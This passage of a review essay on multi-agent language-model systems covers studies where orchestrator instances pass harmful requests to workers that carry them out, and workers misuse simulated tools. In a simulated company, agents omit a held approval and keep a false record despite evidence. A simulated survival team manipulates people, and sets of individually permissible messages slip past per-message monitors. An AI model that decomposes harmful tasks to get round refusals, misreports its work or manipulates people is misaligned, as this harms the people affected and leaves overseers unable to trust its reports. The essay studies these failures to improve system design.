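| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Ying and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that delegation greatly increases harm for most of the models, but the third column makes this doubtful. GPT-5's workers fully carried out 18 briefs, but the study's own grader judged that only one of all GPT-5's briefs had kept the harmful aim, so it rated at least 17 of the 18 as safe. Ying and colleagues infer that the orchestrators hadn't removed all the harm, but some of these workers may just have done harmless tasks.

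The figures for DeepSeek are more convincing. Its workers fully carried out 38 briefs, of which at most 12 could have been safe, so at least 26 were harmful. Working alone, DeepSeek fully complied with 15 requests. For Qwen, the same calculation gives between 6 and 15 harmful briefs, compared with 7 requests when it worked alone, so delegation may have increased or reduced the harm. With Claude and Kimi, delegation seems to have reduced the harm, since the first instance often refused and the second sometimes did too.

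In another version of the experiment, the workers had simulated tools, and the GPT-5 and Gemini workers used them maliciously in 34.7% of tasks. Some of the briefs that seemed safe may therefore have been dangerous. But no single instance had the same tools, so this doesn't show that delegation caused the misuse. The orchestrators were also under pressure to finish the task, unlike the single instances, and this alone could have made them less likely to refuse.

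### A service company and a desert island

Harm can also come from a series of small omissions. Rohit Krishnan's essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, published on Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated company in which five instances ran operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. An important customer suffered an outage, and the company owed it a credit if the outage lasted too long. The finance instance wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that someone had decided to hold an approval. Engineering relied on that note and left out the decision, and operations relied on engineering's note. All five then received decisive evidence of what had happened but kept to their story. The billing system's outage clock stayed stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger the credit.

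A single instance that ran through the same scenario from the same starting conditions kept the record accurate. This control is the essay's best evidence, but the essay gives neither the number of runs nor the name of the model. Krishnan also says that several earlier scenarios produced no such drift, and that he revised the set-up until one did. The simulation therefore shows that a team can go wrong in this way, but not how often. The failed attempts may be just as useful to a designer, because when all the roles could read the same lasting document, they behaved like a group editing one note and the problem went away.

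A single instance doesn't always look better than a team. In a simulated plane crash on a remote island, Claude Sonnet 4 had to keep ten human survivors alive, either as one robot or as a team of three. The lone robot took command, and nearly 70% of its actions were leading and coordinating. It appointed a second-in-command and announced that there would be "no discussion". The teams were less decisive and sometimes duplicated work, but they were more willing to let the survivors make decisions, such as who should get water first. The teams could also be manipulative, and at one point their members contradicted one another about who was still alive.

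Each set-up had only three runs, and the set-ups differed in more than the number of robots. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4 described events to each robot, and inconsistencies between their accounts probably caused the confusion about the dead. The lone robot's instructions may also have encouraged it to act without seeking consent. At most, the comparison suggests that a single instance can have faults that a team would reduce, and that a fair test needs to measure more than one kind of harm.

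### Agreement and lone voices

Peer review might fail because the reviewers are too much alike. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places instances on a square grid and separates the effect of the model's own leaning on their choices from the effect of neighbouring instances. In the three open-weight models it tests, the model's leaning can have a far stronger effect than the neighbours. When it does, agreement among ten instances is no better evidence than ten answers from one instance. This seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that instances often follow a majority against their own leaning, but that experiment used different models and showed each instance everyone's opinion. Neither experiment involved a harmful task, so they help explain why review fails but don't measure its failure.

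The objectors in the consultancy were ignored, but a lone member of a group may also have too much influence. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) used scenarios based on real incident reports from fields such as aviation and law enforcement, in which eight models had to decide whether to comply with a request, refuse it or refer it to someone else. When members of a group disagreed, one specialist's recommendation could have a disproportionate influence on the final decision, depending on the model and the specialist's role. The results could differ from the consultancy's because a final responder weighed the recommendations in these groups, whereas members of the consultancy chose whom to email.

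### Were the members aligned to begin with?

None of these comparisons started with perfectly aligned members. Opus 4.1's solo proposals averaged 5.75 out of 7 on ethics, excluding refusals. In the news run with the inverted ranking, the single instance filled a fifth of its list with misinformation. Working alone, each of the six models that received harmful requests fully complied with at least 14% of them. The results therefore count against the looser claim, that a model which tests well alone will behave as well in a team, rather than the strict one.

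The strict claim is hard to test, as the run with the inverted ranking shows. If the coder's brief mentioned the limit on misinformation, the coder's call didn't follow its instructions, so the run is not a counterexample. If the project manager left the limit out of the brief, the coder's call may have done nothing wrong, but the manager's call may have been at fault.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) comes closest to looking for runs in which every call is blameless. It studies groups in which each message is permissible by itself but several together support a rule violation. It replays these exchanges with selected messages removed to see whether the members behave differently. If removing a permissible message prevents the violation, that message contributed to it, even though a monitor reading each message separately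 would have had no reason to block it.

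## Can a system be more reliable than the calls in it?

A well-designed system might produce good results from calls that are often wrong, although good calls don't guarantee a good system. Computers, for example, store data reliably on chips that occasionally flip a bit, because error-correcting codes detect and repair the errors. The simplest equivalent for language models is to ask several calls the same question and take the majority answer.

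### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three calls check whether a bus price is current, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If the calls always make their mistakes together, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single call. Voting also improves reliability only if each call is right more often than wrong. If three independent calls are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

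Most panels fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of n correlated voters is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a figure of about ten independent votes for a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1. The formula measures how much the vote share varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right.

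Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a limit on accuracy itself. In their simplest model, even an infinitely large panel is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one voter, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is now the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes. If p is 0.9 and ρ is 0.6, the panel is wrong about 4.9% of the time. Three independent voters of the same accuracy would do better, with an error rate of 2.8%.

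### How often models make the same mistake

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims were supported, solutions and programs were correct, and answers were true. The correlation was about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples hardly helped. A scaffold that polls copies of one model on such questions therefore mostly gets the same answer several times.

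In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

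Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

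*Model Capability Dominates* gave each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics, but varying the prompts did not fix the problem. Using different models can work better. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can outperform process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The method compares answers that a program can match exactly, and it depends on the models making different mistakes. Agreement alone is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups that agreed almost completely on a disguised version of a familiar problem were mostly wrong.

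### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a model's mistakes are occasional slips. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models of 2025 could reliably manage only five or six disks in a single attempt. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

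Each call handled a single move. It received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The control code collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since either was a sign that the model had become confused.

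If each call is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, a system that requires a lead of k votes completes s moves with probability

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and no voting, the system would almost certainly fail within several thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises its chance of completing all million moves to 99.9%. With p = 0.99, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. Requiring one more vote can therefore largely make up for a model that errs ten times as often.

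These votes came from copies of one model, and Li and Hai's results suggest that such voting should hardly help. It helped here because GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes on this puzzle were scattered across positions. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 sample positions, it never failed on the same position both times. Mistakes still sometimes coincided, though. One move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, and discarding confused answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

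*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how voting fails when mistakes are consistent. In its second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of pieces on a line. With 12 pieces in each block, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but on a few of them OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. On such moves, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Under the formula above, if a call is right 40% of the time, the correct answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes and less than 2% of the time with a required lead of ten.

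When samples disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had calls predict eight moves ahead and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces in each block. They also found that the difficult moves differed largely from model to model, so a panel of different models might have helped more here than it did in Kohli's test.

### Voting on values

A trained preference is more like one of those hard moves than a slip. Suppose each call has a 70% chance of favouring the manufacturers' figures over the drivers' experience. If nine calls vote independently, the majority favours the manufacturers' figures 90% of the time, so voting makes the bias more consistent.

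Meyerson and colleagues could also compare answers exactly and measure the error rate in advance, because they knew the right move for every position. Two paragraphs about whether a pay cut is fair will rarely match word for word. A model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but if people disagree about which answer is right, nobody can tell whether p is above one half.

Voting on each step also can't correct a fault that comes from how the steps combine. A Hanoi solution can't have this kind of fault, because it is correct if every move is correct. But the lender that set its rates by district could have ten calls vote on each step: the ranking, the rates and the letter. Each result would be accurate, and customers with the same repayment record would still pay different rates.

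Some tests of judgement also suggest that votes would overlap. Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent votes on a test of which response was preferable. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited jobs, and subtracted a human rating from each model's. For typical pairs of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since one eccentric rating shifts the difference for every model in the same direction. Neither test concerned ethics directly.

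Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny tasks would make AI systems safer, because developers could restrict and audit each call more easily and collusion between calls would be harder. They didn't test this. A drawback of tiny tasks is that a call given only one move of a larger plan can't object to the plan.

### Separate roles and separate information

Human organisations also make themselves more reliable by dividing up roles and information. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system that writes documents. An instance called the Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator checks the draft against the same sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, so it has to judge whether the text would convince a reader who doesn't know the evidence. The code gives the Critic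 no function for retrieving the sources, so no prompt can make it look at them. A draft that scores below about 85 goes back to the Composer.

The system attempted 474 writing tasks and completed 327. The Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 documents (52%) contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last versions. One task was to write a literature summary, but the only source was a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, and later produced a plain bibliography that scored 28. On the fourth attempt, it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this version scored 85.

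Waites describes this refusal as uninstructed, but the Composer's prompt forbade fabrication. Waites also treats the near-even split between accepted and rejected documents as evidence that the checking was genuine, although a checker that tossed a coin would produce the same split. The rising scores come from the Critic that the Composer was trying to satisfy. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, such scores rose while human ratings stalled.

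Waites acknowledges that the system has not been compared with a single instance, or with a version that only tells the Critic to ignore the sources. All the instances ran on Claude 4.5 models under human supervision, and the system wrote the paper about itself. The results show that this kind of organisation can work cheaply, at about $0.29 in model use per completed task, but they can't show how much of its reliability comes from the structure.

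Giving the two checkers different information helps them find different faults, but it doesn't give the system two chances to find the same one. If the Corroborator misses a false claim, the Critic has no source to compare it with. A second checker with access to the sources could catch some of these errors, but only where it doesn't make the same mistake as the Corroborator.

Rules in the code can depend less on the model. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) keeps a system's rules fixed while removing the model, stopping it halfway through a task, replacing it with a panel of language models, or misleading it through a trusted source. The rules' guarantees held every time, including the guarantee that the system could reconstruct its obligations from its records alone. The bank's shared query counter works the same way, but neither helps with a value that nobody can express as a rule.

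### What a builder can do

Constraints on the whole system belong in every brief. Srinivasan and colleagues tested something close to this when they gave teams a safety document, which improved results on both software tasks. Meyerson and colleagues included the full strategy and position in every prompt, but didn't test what happened without them. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured what is lost by passing on summaries instead. On a bookkeeping task, a chain of instances that each handled five transactions beat a single instance at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, despite losing some information at each handoff. Copying the constraints word for word should prevent their loss at handoffs, though Anchan and Sen didn't test this.

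One component should have all the relevant information and the authority to act on it. This measure has the most direct experimental support, since the teams Srinivasan and colleagues tested did better with both a safety lead and a safety document than with either alone.

Objections should be able to stop the work, since adding reviewers did not by itself close the ethics gap in teams. Suppose each of three checkers passes 20% of bad drafts and rejects 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results under different rules are:

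| Rule | Bad drafts that pass | Good drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 20% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one objection stops the draft | 0.8% | 27.1% |

If the checkers always make the same mistakes, all three rules give the results in the first row. Li and Hai tested how many approvals a panel should require. When they chose the number according to the severity of each kind of mistake and allowed for shared errors, the severity-weighted total of mistakes fell by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Their questions had known answers, so applying the result to ethical objections is an inference. Waites's Corroborator can stop a draft, but the study didn't compare it with a system in which it couldn't.

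Finally, builders should test the assembled system, because a model's scores when working alone did not reliably predict its scores in a team. This advice is based on those comparisons, which didn't measure how much harm such testing prevents. The tests also need enough runs to reveal rare faults. If a system causes serious harm in 1% of runs, 30 independent test runs have a 74% chance of missing it, while 300 have about a 5% chance.
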